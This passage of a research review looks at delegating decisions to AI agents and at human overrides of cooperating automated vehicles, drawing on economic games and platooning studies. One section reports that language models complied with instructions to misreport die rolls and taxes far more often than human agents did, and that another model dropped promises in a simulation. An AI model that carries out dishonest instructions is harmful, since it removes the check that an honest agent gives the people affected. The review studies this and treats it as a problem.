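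### What a group loses when nobody can intervene

Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested delegation in a game where a group must avoid a shared loss. Each of six players starts with 40 units of money and contributes 0, 2 or 4 units to a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses everything.

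If all six players contribute 2 per round, they reach the target exactly and keep 20 each. A player who contributes nothing keeps all 40 if the other five make up the difference, but keeps 4 on average if they don't.

Some participants played the game directly, some chose one of five ready-made agents, and others set their own agent's rule for responding to the group's contributions. Nobody could change an agent once the game started. Of the groups that played directly, 8 out of 12 reached the target, compared with 13 out of 15 with ready-made agents and 7 out of 8 with customised ones. The researchers suggest that an agent works as a commitment device, because it stops its principal from giving in to temptation or reacting to a perceived betrayal.

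These numbers are small. If delegation made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about one time in six. Of the agents that followed rules people had written, about 41% compensated for others by contributing more when the group fell short, while 10% reciprocated by contributing more when others did. Only 8% never contributed. A group with many compensating agents can make up for a defection without setting off retaliation, but it also rewards the defector.

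A larger follow-up found that delegating can make groups much less likely to succeed. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports on 460 people in groups of four, each with a target of 80 and a 50% risk of losing everything if the group missed it. When players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4, 91% of the groups that played directly reached the target, but only about half of the delegating groups did. With only three possible contributions, the two kinds of group did about equally well.

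The delegating groups often contributed enough on average, but their totals varied widely around the target. People playing directly could watch the account and adjust their contributions, whereas delegators could not change their agents' rules before the game ended. The ability to intervene would probably have helped the delegating groups.

Participants could revise their agents once, before an unannounced second game. Delegators whose group had failed in the first game then raised their contributions much more than those whose group had succeeded. Among groups that played directly, those that had failed tended to contribute less in the second game than those that had succeeded. This contrast is tentative because only seven directly playing groups had failed, but it suggests that principals who have time to reflect may intervene to repair cooperation.

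### When vague instructions make cheating easier

Delegation looks much worse in Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, while the others had to use one of three interfaces to instruct a machine:

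- **Rules:** they stated which number the machine should report for each possible roll.
- **Examples:** they chose one of three sets of training data, which showed honest reporting, some cheating or constant sixes.
- **A goal:** they set a seven-position dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. That fell to 75% when they delegated with rules, 50% with examples and 15% with the dial. A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. The researchers argue that a rule forces people to spell out the lie, while a goal set with the dial lets them profit from it without saying how.

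The dial probably exaggerates the drop in honesty. Köbis and colleagues counted participants as honest only if they chose the most accurate setting, which a random choice would produce 14% of the time. They counted anyone who chose the middle as a reasonable compromise as a partial cheat. But the main results also held when they compared the size of the reported rolls, so the scoring can't explain the whole effect.

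This experiment is relevant to overrides made through settings. An owner who selects "assertive driving" gives the car a goal and leaves its software to determine which promises to break. A prompt reading "Close the gap you promised to the car on your left?" would make the defection explicit. Judging by the difference in results between the rules and the dial, fewer owners would then choose to defect, though the experiments did not involve driving.

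### Agents that obey and people who refuse

Köbis and colleagues also asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. Participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions requested some cheating, and they did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to. A similar experiment on tax, in which 35% of declared earnings went to the Red Cross, found a small difference. On average, participants intended machines to declare 83% of their income and human agents 85%.

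The agents differed much more. When told to cheat fully, human agents complied only about 25 to 40% of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) complied about 95% of the time in the die game and 60% in the tax game. A human chauffeur told to close a promised gap might well refuse, and a principal who replaces the chauffeur with software may lose that check.

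The four models are several generations old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models. But the problem remains, since the much newer gpt-6.1-sol readily dropped promises in Wei and colleagues' office simulation when it had no policy to follow.

Some warnings helped more than others. In the die game, three of the four models still complied with most requests to cheat after a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, which the researchers automatically added to the end of the principal's instructions. An owner who wants to break a promise has no reason to add such a ban, so the car's manufacturer or the operator of the shared system would have to add it, and would have to foresee the particular kind of defection.

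### Interface, timing or stakes

Delegating groups did better in the first collective-risk experiment, but delegation went with less success in the follow-up and less honesty in the die game:

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Acting directly | Through an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and colleagues, ready-made agents | Groups reaching the target | 67% | 87% |
| Terrucha and colleagues, five possible contributions | Groups reaching the target | 91% | about 50% |
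| Köbis and colleagues, rules | Honest participants | 95% | 75% |
| Köbis and colleagues, goal dial | Honest participants | 95% | 15% |

The interface explains part of the difference. The last two rows differ only in how people gave instructions, while the game, the money and the timing are the same. The collective-risk experiments also used explicit instructions, since participants had to decide how much their agents would contribute.

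But honesty in the die game still fell from 95% to 75% when participants wrote explicit rules in advance, a drop the researchers had not expected. So planning ahead doesn't reliably make people behave better.

A plausible reason is that planning helps only when people would otherwise choose selfishly on impulse. In the collective-risk game, a player who thinks ahead sees that everyone would lose heavily if the group missed the target, whereas lying in the die game earns a player just as much however long they think about it.

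Some results don't fit that explanation. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes experiments in which participants had full control over their agent's behaviour. Delegation made people more generous in the dictator game, where one player decides how much to give another, but it reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. In a stag hunt, cooperating is the best choice for anyone who expects the other player to cooperate, so planning ahead should have increased cooperation.

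Perhaps people expect other people's agents to be selfish. That could explain the results in the stag hunt, but in the snowdrift game a player who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating. The effect of delegation seems to depend on the game in ways that nobody has fully explained.

The timing of control may also matter because a machine can either assist a person's decisions or replace them. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado et al., 2023), 150 pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles towards a conflict in which one driver had to give way. Automatic braking made the drivers give way more often, but their habit of returning favours collapsed when they left the coordination to the machine. An owner who rarely has to negotiate with other drivers may therefore be less considerate after taking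 the wheel.

Stakes are the hardest explanation to test because none of these experiments varied only the amount of money. Terrucha and colleagues came closest by lowering the risk of loss from 90% to 50%. At 90%, members of a group that reaches the target through equal contributions keep 20 units each, while members of a group that contributes nothing can expect to keep 4. At 50%, members of either group can expect to keep 20, so cooperation no longer pays better on average. That might help explain why delegation lost its apparent advantage, but the researchers also changed the group size.

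### Exploiting an agent that cooperates

An owner who sees that another car has committed itself can take advantage of it. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar choice with 403 people in the United States. In its trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or hand the decision to the second player. The second player then either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents, so exploiting the first player's trust earned the second player an extra 60 cents and cost the first player $1.40.

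When a human had trusted them, 75% of second players chose the equal split, compared with only 34% when an AI agent had. They had expected humans and AI agents to cooperate about equally often, so distrust can't explain the gap. A simple wish to beat machines can't explain it either, because people cooperated with AI agents almost as often as with humans (80% versus 86%) in a stag hunt, where defecting against a cooperative partner earns less than cooperating.

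The pattern varies by country. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan. In the trust game, 56% of second players returned an AI agent's trust and 66% returned a human's, a difference that could be due to chance. People in Japan who had exploited an AI agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States. A designer who assumed the American rate everywhere could badly misjudge how often principals exploit compliant agents.

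It also matters whether people think of the person the agent represents. *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports a dictator game in which participants were almost twice as willing to share with a machine when told that a human would receive its earnings as when told nothing about the earnings. Agents in an ecosystem always have principals, and cars often have passengers, so making those people more noticeable might discourage some selfish overrides, although a driver has little time to think about them.

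More recent work suggests that conversation can lead people to cooperate with machines as much as with humans. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. A chat before the first round raised cooperation with the model from 49% to 84%. With chat before every round, people cooperated with the model at least as much as with another human. They tended to cooperate with the model unconditionally, while they reciprocated with humans.

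*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* found that agents acting fairly received as much cooperation as humans did, but selfish and altruistic agents did not. Whether a player is labelled as a human or an AI may hardly matter when people see only their group's total contributions. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) put three people in a group with a computer player labelled either "human" or "AI", and found that the group's behaviour predicted cooperation but the label didn't.

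These findings are more useful for principals whose coding agents share a repository than for drivers who meet once and cannot talk. The drivers' choice is more like the second player's in the trust game.

### How often would people override, and why?

In most of these experiments, agents play to the end without interruption, so no overrides occur. But when Köbis and colleagues tested instructions in ordinary language, 74% of participants said afterwards that they would rather do the task themselves next time. This preference was strongest among honest participants, so a principal who wants to take over is not necessarily planning to cheat.

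Most of the delegators in Fernández Domingos and colleagues' experiment also preferred to play for themselves, even though their groups had succeeded more often. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that unequal earnings may explain this. Misplaced blame is another possible motive. In a separate treatment, groups of three people and three agents played together. Of the 15 people whose groups failed, 80% thought the humans had contributed more, when the agents had actually contributed very slightly more. Principals who wrongly believe that other agents are taking advantage of them may respond by overriding their own.

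RC Trust found that people were more likely to delegate again if delegating had earned them more than playing for themselves. An agent that keeps promises that reduce its principal's earnings could therefore lose the principal's support even when it is working as intended.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) comes closer to testing overrides during play. Participants bargained in groups and, in one of three games, could choose each turn whether to act themselves or let an AI delegate act for them. The delegate's moves took effect at once, so a player could read its reasons but not veto the move, and could take over only on the next turn. The other players could not see who had made a move, as when a merging car has no way to detect whether software or a person is controlling the car behind.

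Even so, a player who takes over in this game is replacing the negotiator, which doesn't necessarily break any promise the delegate has made. The game is also much slower than the motorway case. The delegate's average response time of 10.55 seconds took up 18.3% of the time available for a decision, so players had almost a minute, while the owner on the motorway can close a promised gap in about four seconds.

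An experiment on overrides would need agents that make promises, other players who rely on those promises, and principals who can override their agents at any moment. It would also need occasional emergencies that only the principal can see, because otherwise every override would look selfish. Real drivers often take over because they distrust the software or see a hazard, and none of these money games gives players either reason to override.

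Small stakes could bias the results in either direction. A gain of 60 cents tempts people less than catching a flight would, but a loss of $1.40 also deters them less than the risk of injuring someone. Playing with anonymous strangers is a realistic model of driving on a motorway, but much less so of dealings between companies that work with one another every week.

Rare overrides are hard to measure. If none of 100 participants overrode their agents, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Such an experiment also wouldn't normally show whether overrides come in clusters, because researchers usually keep groups separate and don't send every participant the same alarming news at once.

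## Studies of drivers who take over a cooperating vehicle

Traffic engineers have come closer than economists to observing overrides as they happen, because a driver can take over at any moment and a simulator logs the exact time. Their studies cover why drivers take over, how the disturbance spreads to the vehicles behind, and how the rest of a platoon can adapt. None of them includes a driver who breaks a promise to a stranger for personal gain, so they are more useful for understanding the consequences of overrides than the temptation to override.

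### Miniature cars that make room for one another

Hyldmar, He and Prorok (2019), in *A Fleet of Miniature Cars for Experiments in Cooperative Driving*, drove 16 robotic cars, each about 20 cm long, around a two-lane track. One workstation sent commands to all of them by radio, but it ran a separate planner for each car. In cooperative mode, a lane change worked like this:

1. A car that is about to change lanes tells every car within 2 m which position it intends to take. The others act as if a virtual car already occupied that position.
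2. The virtual car has a weight between 0 and 1, which stands for urgency. The weight rises as the real car gets closer to the vehicle in front of it.
3. Cars behind the virtual car slow down for it, and do so more strongly if the weight is high.
4. Cars just ahead of the virtual car speed up to leave more room.
5. The real car moves over once the actual gap passes its safety checks.

In the fourth step, a car multiplies its usual target speed by 1 + w(c − s)/c, where w is the urgency, c is the 2 m radio range and s is the distance back to the virtual car. If the urgency is 1 and the virtual car is 0.5 m behind, a car that normally aims for 0.4 m/s aims for 0.7 m/s.

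No car in this scheme is committed to cooperating. If a neighbour ignores the request, the car trying to move over has to wait. A neighbour that makes room and then stops cooperating is more of a problem, because cooperating cars accept tighter gaps. With the normal settings, a car in cooperative mode will move in front of a follower that then has to brake at up to 0.5 m/s², compared with 0.35 m/s² without cooperation.

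To test the scheme, the researchers ordered one car to stop 20 seconds into a 200-second run, which blocked its lane. When each car drove for itself, a queue of up to five cars built up behind the obstacle. When the cars cooperated, they barely had to stop. The researchers measured throughput in cars per second:

| Settings | Each car for itself | Cooperative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.245 ± 0.036 | 0.330 ± 0.038 | 35% |
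| Aggressive | 0.277 ± 0.045 | 0.393 ± 0.211 | 42% |

The 42% is much less certain than the 35%, because the spread of 0.211 is nearly twice the gain. The word "aggressive" is also misleading, because it means that all the cars accelerated harder and changed lanes more readily, not that any of them broke the protocol.

The University of Cambridge's *Can cars talk to each other?* reported that traffic improved by at least 35% when cars cooperated. The stopped car was present both with and without cooperation and was not bound by any agreement with the other cars, so the figure is not evidence about overrides.

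In another trial, which came closer to a takeover, a person used a joystick to drive one car among ten automated cars in cooperative mode. In the manual setting, the player controlled speed and steering directly and so could have cut in or closed a gap at will. Hyldmar and colleagues only plotted the cars' paths in this trial. They published no throughput for it and no matching run without the player, so it does not show whether cooperation kept its benefits with a hostile driver on the road. An article in Verdict could easily leave readers thinking that it did, because it reported that the automated cars gave way to an aggressive human driver and also gave an improvement of 45% "when compared to aggressive driving".

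### Why drivers take over

In *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024) distinguish takeovers that the car requests from voluntary ones. They cite an estimate from ordinary road driving that drivers take over voluntarily about once every four miles.

In the researchers' own experiment, 48 people drove a simulated motorway for about three minutes at a time. Each participant drove once manually and then tried two automated styles, one conservative and one aggressive. In every drive they followed a car that slowed down and sped up again, and in the automated drives they could switch the automation off with a button on the steering wheel. They earned a cash bonus for reaching an imaginary work meeting on time, and lost some or all of it if they arrived late, crashed or broke the speed limit while driving manually.

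Participants took over 34 times, 19 from the conservative style and 15 from the aggressive one. Zhong and colleagues count 48 automated scenarios, which gives a takeover rate of 71%. However, if 48 people each took two automated drives, there would be 96 drives and the rate would be 35%, which is still high for a three-minute drive.

To explain the timing, the researchers use a model in which distrust builds up until the driver acts:

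E(t) = E(t − 1) + d·U(t) + noise

Here E is the driver's accumulated distrust and d is how quickly this driver accumulates it. U measures, from 0 to 1, how far the car's driving departs from what the driver wants. It is a weighted average of the difference between the car's following distance and the driver's own, the difference in speed, and how late the car seems likely to arrive. The model updates E every 0.1 seconds, and the driver takes over when E passes a personal threshold.

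Suppose the threshold is 60, d is 1 and E starts at zero. If U stays at 0.2, the driver takes over after 300 steps, or 30 seconds. If U stays at 0.3, it takes 20 seconds. A driver can therefore take over after a long run of small annoyances when no hazard is in sight, so other agents that look for a cause on the road won't find one.

Takeovers rose sharply between the 30th and 50th second, while the cars were recovering from the slowdown. Drivers' initial distrust of the automation seemed to matter little, but the data barely narrowed down its level, so the experiment may have been unable to measure it.

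The model implies that drivers are more likely to override a car that keeps a promise to yield when they would not have yielded themselves. Opening a gap for a stranger makes the car drop back, lose speed and arrive slightly later, which raises all three parts of U for such drivers. Zhong and colleagues didn't test this implication.

### What one takeover does to the cars behind

In the typical cases that Zhong and colleagues show, the driver slowed sharply on taking over. To see how far the slowdown spread, they simulated five human-driven cars following behind. They used 29 of the 34 takeovers, excluding four in which the driver also changed lanes and one that happened during the initial acceleration. They ran the simulation 3,000 times with the takeover and 3,000 times without it, and measured how far each car's speed departed from a steady 26.2 m/s.

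The takeover made the departure much larger in the first car and made the disturbance grow faster from each car to the next. Stop-and-go waves form this way because each follower reacts late and has to slow down more than the car in front did.

The simulated followers had no radio links and were not in a platoon. In a platoon, radio messages would have warned them sooner, but they would also have been much closer together. The simulation can't show which effect would be larger.

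### Making takeovers rarer

One response is to give drivers less reason to take over. Zhong and colleagues trained a controller by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to raise a score. The score fell when U rose or when a disturbance grew from one car to the next. Keeping U low conflicts with limiting disturbances, because human drivers tend to amplify them and a car that drove just like its owner would too.

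In 2,000 simulated drives, the new controller led to over 12% fewer takeovers than the simulator's original controller and over 30% fewer than a controller fitted to data from real automated cars. The simulated drivers were copies of the distrust model, and the controller had learned to limit the quantity that makes those copies take over. The result shows that the training worked, but nobody has driven with the controller, so it is still unknown whether people would also take over less often.

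Zhong and colleagues acknowledge the objection that reducing interventions may restrict drivers' freedom of action and perhaps affect safety. They reply that their controller reduces only unnecessary interventions, by making the car behave more as the driver prefers. Drivers can still take over whenever they like, and when they do, the disturbance is smaller than with the other controllers.

The reply works for freedom, because the button still does the same thing and a driver who no longer wants to press it has lost nothing. It is weaker on safety, because the model cannot distinguish necessary interventions from unnecessary ones. A car that follows too closely raises U whether the driver is fussy or the sensor is faulty. A controller that imitates its owner well may also lead the owner to pay less attention.

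A second simulator study gives some support to that worry. Hager, Sabry and colleagues (2026), in *In-Vehicle Human–Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning*, put 50 people in a moving simulator, where their simulated car followed 10 m behind an automated car at 80 km/h. In half the runs, a display showed whether the platoon link was working and how far away the front car was. While the platoon was intact, participants intervened about 80% more often without the display.

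Then the front car braked, the platoon link cut out and the participant had to react. Participants crashed in 56 of 145 runs with the display and in 32 of 148 without it. The difference was not statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for the order of the runs, and reaction times did not differ measurably. But the range of uncertainty is wide, from an 11% reduction in the odds of a crash with the display to a tripling.

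Some of the interventions may have been protective. Participants stepped in when they thought the gap was too short, and a wider gap gives the driver more time to brake. A low number of takeovers is therefore weak evidence of safety on its own.

### Keeping a platoon together around a human driver

However well a car is designed, some owners will take over, and the other vehicles need a way to respond. Kennedy, Heinovski and colleagues (2023), in *Centralized Model Predictive Control with Human-Driver Interaction for Platooning*, designed a central controller that commands every car in a platoon and allows for one of them leaving its control. Ten times a second, it goes through these steps:

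1. It checks whether every car applied its last command. If one didn't, the controller treats that car as human-driven.
2. It stops commanding that car but keeps it in its model of the platoon.
3. It resets the target speed and positions of the whole platoon to match the human-driven car, and plans a gradual return to the original speed.
4. It predicts the human driver's next 1.5 seconds. It assumes that the driver will leave the pedals as they are, unless that would exceed the speed limit or the car's braking and acceleration limits.
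5. It looks for commands that keep the other cars within their limits on distance, speed and acceleration for those 1.5 seconds. From these it picks the ones that stay closest to the targets.
6. It applies only the first 0.1 seconds of the plan and then starts again.

The researchers simulated five cars travelling at 100 km/h. The driver of the third car made an emergency stop, later drove on at 11 m/s, and handed back control 150 seconds after first braking. The controller reacted within a tenth of a second, and all five cars stopped before any distance fell below the minimum. Kennedy and colleagues note that a simpler controller using only the current state would have ordered the fourth and fifth cars to drive through the third.

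Staying above the minimum distance doesn't rule out a collision. The controller measures distances from front bumper to front bumper, and the simulation used a minimum of 2 m for cars 2.5 m long.

The two cars in front stopped as well, although nothing blocked their way. Kennedy and colleagues chose this because they consider keeping the platoon together more important than letting the front cars continue. This design may suit a haulage firm that owns every lorry, but if the cars belong to different people, it lets any owner stop all the others.

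### A driver who breaks the speed limit

The controller's prediction relies on the human driver obeying the speed limit. A driver who makes an emergency stop still obeys it, and endangers only the cars behind, which can also brake. An owner who accelerates, like the one in the merging example, endangers the car in front.

In the simulated platoon, the third car starts with a 10.6 m gap to the second. If its driver speeds up to 108 km/h, just 8 km/h over the limit, at the platoon's maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², the third car reaches the second in about five seconds. The second car could avoid the crash by speeding up too, but the controller holds it to the speed limit, so only the third car's driver can prevent the crash.

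Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that a driver who breaks these assumptions could make the controller "infeasible", meaning that no set of commands satisfies all its limits. Their algorithm has no step for that case. The same problem arises if the human-driven car can brake harder than the assumed 6 m/s², because the car behind it then needs more distance, as the earlier following-distance calculation showed.

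A more cautious design would assume only that the driver can't exceed the car's physical limits. It would then have to either let the compliant cars briefly break the speed limit or space all the cars further apart. Wider spacing gives up some of the road-space savings that make platoons attractive, even on journeys when nobody takes over.

The design also requires perfect communication and one controller with authority over every car, which independent owners may not accept. Segata, Ghiro and Lo Cigno simulated a looser arrangement in *On the Progressive Introduction of Heterogeneous CACC Capabilities*. Each car in their platoons used one of two rules for cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), the technology behind platoons. Under the first, a car keeps a fixed distance from the car ahead and uses messages from both that car and the platoon's leader. Under the second, it keeps a fixed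 time gap and uses messages only from the car ahead.

A car that uses the first rule can't safely keep following the original leader if a car in between behaves differently. Segata and colleagues therefore had it treat the nearest such car as its new leader. In platoons of four, the smallest gaps were at most 18 cm smaller than in platoons that used a single rule. In 200 random platoons of 16, the largest reduction was 41 cm.

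Cars behind a human driver could regroup in the same way, with no central controller. The simulations support this only indirectly, because both rules were well-behaved and every car reported its movements correctly, while a person who has just taken the wheel is a much less predictable leader.

### Handing over control gradually

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, try to make drivers more predictable when they take over. They cite evidence that people need seven to nine seconds to regain their driving ability after using automation. Vehicles in a platoon may follow each other at gaps of half a second, and a driver who suddenly has control at that distance can be frightened into braking hard.

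Their answer is to combine the driver's command with the machine's for a while:

acceleration = h × driver's command + (1 − h) × machine's command

The driver's share, h, can stay constant or rise steadily from 0 to 1. The machine calculates how the driver is likely to respond to each possible command and chooses the command with the best result for the platoon.

Wang and colleagues tested this in simulation, with modelled drivers instead of people. Disturbances shrank as they passed along the platoon when the driver's share of control was below 32.7%, and grew when it was above 40%. When the vehicle ahead of the platoon braked hard, the platoon kept a safe distance if the drivers' share was below 40%, but collisions became unavoidable when drivers had most of the control. The researchers recommend keeping the share below 30% until the gap is large enough.

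They also report that their method reduces the effect on the traffic behind by up to 60%. That figure compares 100 seconds of disturbance when drivers have full control with 40 seconds when the machine does, so it measures the benefit of not handing over at all. A real handover would reduce the disturbance by less. Every car in these platoons shared control with its driver, so the simulations don't show how compliant cars fare when only one owner takes over.

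Shared control would weaken a selfish override. If the owner in the merging example commands 2 m/s² with a 30% share while the machine commands no acceleration, the car speeds up at only 0.6 m/s². It starts 2 m/s slower than the surrounding traffic because it braked to open the gap, so the gap keeps growing for about three seconds before it shrinks. Closing the promised gap takes nearly ten seconds in total instead of four, which may be enough for the merging car to finish or turn back. The machine could cancel the override entirely by commanding gentle braking of about 0.9 m/s².

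Limiting the driver's share of control would weaken a justified override as much as an unjustified one. Suppose a driver at 25 m/s sees an obstacle that the sensors have missed and brakes at 6 m/s². With full control, the driver stops the car in 52 m. If the driver has only a 30% share and the machine doesn't brake, the car slows at 1.8 m/s² and takes 174 m to stop.

Letting hard braking through at full strength would solve this, but Wang and colleagues set out to prevent hard braking by startled drivers. Diluting only the accelerator instead would protect the merging car and leave emergency stops alone. But it would expose the cars behind to needless emergency stops and hinder a driver who needs to accelerate out of danger.

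### Platoon break-ups on a public road

*Cooperative adaptive cruise control and intelligent traffic signal interaction* (Calvert and van Arem, 2020) describes a field test of how platoons cope with interruptions in ordinary traffic. In September 2018, seven cars drove a 12 km main road near Amsterdam with five sets of traffic lights. Other drivers didn't know about the test. In cooperative mode, each car left a gap of 0.6 seconds plus 5 m.

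| Platoon | Time in cooperative mode | Disengagements per car | Average spell in a platoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cars | 76% | 9 | 122 s |
| 7 cars | 52% | 18 | 49 s |

Most break-ups happened because another vehicle cut in, usually near a junction where drivers were merging or changing lanes to turn off. Those drivers had made no agreement with the platoon, but the car behind still had to stop relying on the vehicle it had been following.

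The car dropped out of cooperative mode by switching to ordinary adaptive cruise control, which uses only the car's own sensors. The protocol had never allowed the cars to get very close, so at 100 km/h the gap had to grow only from about 22 m to 27 m. The cars behind stayed in cooperative mode and followed the one that had dropped out, so the platoon split into two shorter ones.

Cars could rejoin when they caught up, often at a red light, but this depended largely on luck. In one run, an early cut-in split the platoon, the second group missed a green light that the first had caught, and the two groups never met again. In another, a single car from the second group got through on green, caught up with the first group behind a slow vehicle and rejoined that group.

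The fallback could also spread. In one run, a car that had switched to its own sensors began to speed up and slow down unevenly, and the whole platoon then left cooperative mode as a precaution. The speed swings grew while all the cars relied on their own sensors. A fallback that is safe for one car may therefore work less well when every car uses it at once.

Drivers took over by hand only in runs that used ordinary adaptive cruise control throughout. They later said it had not felt safe, which fits the idea that distrust leads to takeovers. However, they were all trained test drivers, and many had helped develop the system.

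Ordinary owners might be much less patient. Zhong and colleagues cite a rate of one takeover every four miles for drivers outside platoons. If seven owners in a platoon each took over independently at that rate, one of them would take over about every 900 m, or every 37 seconds at 25 m/s.

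## Simulations and road tests of partly cooperative traffic

Outside platoons, where most driving takes place, cooperating cars will probably operate in mixed autonomy for years to come, with automated and human-driven vehicles sharing the road. When a driver overrides a cooperating car, it joins the human-driven majority. How much this harms traffic depends on how the cooperating cars were helping and how many of them remain.

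### One car in a ring of 22

A stop-and-go wave is a band of slow traffic that travels backwards along a road, often with no accident or junction to explain it.

One car can absorb such a wave by holding a steady speed. Suppose the car ahead alternates between ten seconds at 6 m/s and ten seconds at 10 m/s. A follower that stays at 8 m/s closes up by 20 m during each slow spell and falls back by 20 m during each fast one, so it needs 20 m of spare room whenever a slow spell begins. The drivers behind it see a constant speed and have no reason to brake.

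*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports tests of this idea with 22 cars on a circular track. The researchers controlled the speed of only one car, either with software or through its trained driver. They told the other drivers to drive safely and to try to close any widening gap. The controlled car damped the stop-and-go waves. Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) report in *Flow* that this reduced fuel use by 40%.

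*Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which a traffic wave formed and became stable after about 90 seconds. The automated car dissipated the wave soon after its controller was turned on, but the wave reappeared when the car returned to human driving at the end of the experiment. This comes close to an override, although the researchers had planned it and the driver had made no promise to anyone. The whole benefit disappeared because no other car was cooperating.

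### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

Researchers tested the same approach on a public motorway near Nashville from 14 to 18 November 2022. According to Vanderbilt University's *AI-powered cruise control system may pave the way to fuel efficiency*, volunteers drove 100 specially equipped cars on a stretch of Interstate 24 lined with sensors.

*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes a control system with two layers. A central planner collected live traffic data and sent each car a target speed over the mobile phone network. An onboard controller, which replaced the car's ordinary adaptive cruise control, then set the car's speed using the car's own sensors. Because no car's safety depended on commitments from other cars, a volunteer who switched the system off would have made traffic somewhat less smooth without endangering nearby cars.

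Ordinary cruise control releases when the driver brakes, and the volunteers could presumably still disengage theirs this way. It is unclear how often they did, so the test provides little evidence about how overrides affect a fleet.

*Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025) reports that the test brought smoother flow, less congestion and lower energy use for all drivers, but gives no amounts. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) analyses a single car from the test, which drove among 30 to 100 human-driven vehicles and reduced swings in the speed of the traffic around it.

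Some figures linked to the project are easy to mistake for results. Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) said one equipped car could influence up to 20 others, but the team still had months of analysis to do. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) mentions a 10% improvement in energy efficiency, which was the project's goal. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) estimates what smoothing could save, using more than 500,000 vehicle paths computed from nine weeks of rush-hour recordings on the same road. It does not measure what the 100 cars saved.

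### How overrides thin out the cooperators

If a share p of vehicles is automated and owners override a share q of those, the share that still cooperates is

p × (1 − q)

With 5% automated and 30% of those overridden, 3.5% still cooperate. Whether the traffic loses 30% of the benefit depends on whether a cooperating car can do its work alone. A car that damps waves can. A car that follows closely by radio needs a partner directly ahead, and some manoeuvres need three cars or more. If cooperating cars are scattered at random, overrides hit these larger groups harder:

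| | No overrides | 30% overridden | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One given car cooperates | 5% | 3.5% | 30% |
| Two cars in a row cooperate | 0.25% | 0.12% | 51% |
| Three cars in a row cooperate | 0.0125% | 0.0043% | 66% |

Scattering the cooperating cars also leaves gaps in coverage. When 5% of cars cooperate, about 36% of stretches of 20 cars contain no cooperating car. When 3.5% cooperate, that rises to 49%.

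These calculations assume that overrides happen at random, which is probably too optimistic. In the simulator study by Zhong and colleagues, takeovers rose sharply while cars were recovering from a slowdown. If that holds on real roads, drivers will switch off wave damping in the middle of traffic waves, so the share of cars still cooperating will be lowest where damping is most needed.

### A slope or a cliff?

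Automating a small share of vehicles can make a large difference in simulated traffic. Wu and colleagues trained automated cars by reinforcement learning in several road layouts. With 5 to 10% of vehicles automated, average speed across the system was at least 40% higher than with human drivers alone. *Optimal Control of ODE Car-Following Models* (2025) simulated a line of 20 vehicles behind a lead car whose speeds came from a recording on Interstate 24. Automating three of the 20 cut total acceleration by 82% and fuel use by 24%. Neither result measures how much the benefit shrinks when a few of the automated cars drop out.

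Mu, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage*, varied the share much more finely. They ran 100 simulations of 100 vehicles for each traffic mix. Half of the connected vehicles were automated, and the other half had human drivers but still broadcast their movements. When the car ahead wasn't broadcasting, an automated car fell back to ordinary adaptive cruise control.

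The researchers found significant improvements over ordinary cruise control once 40% of vehicles were connected. The gain was gradual, and 40% was the point at which it became large enough to notice. The share of time that automated cars spent cooperating was close to the chance that the car ahead had a radio, and it rose steadily from almost nothing at 2% connected to 9.5% at 10% and 79.3% at 80%.

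An adapted version moved that mark to about 10%. When the car directly ahead sent no messages, the automated car could use messages from the next car ahead. With 10% of vehicles connected, this nearly doubled the time spent cooperating, to 18.2%. It should also reduce the effect of overrides. If owners switched off 30% of the radios, the connected share would fall to 7%, and an automated car would have a connected vehicle in one of the two places ahead about 13.5% of the time, which is still more than the standard version achieved with every radio on.

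Mu and colleagues' work on human-driven connected cars suggests that when an owner takes the wheel, the car can still give useful information to the cars behind it, provided it keeps broadcasting and its messages report what it is actually doing. Designers could therefore take the simple precaution of keeping the broadcast running during an override and changing only its content.

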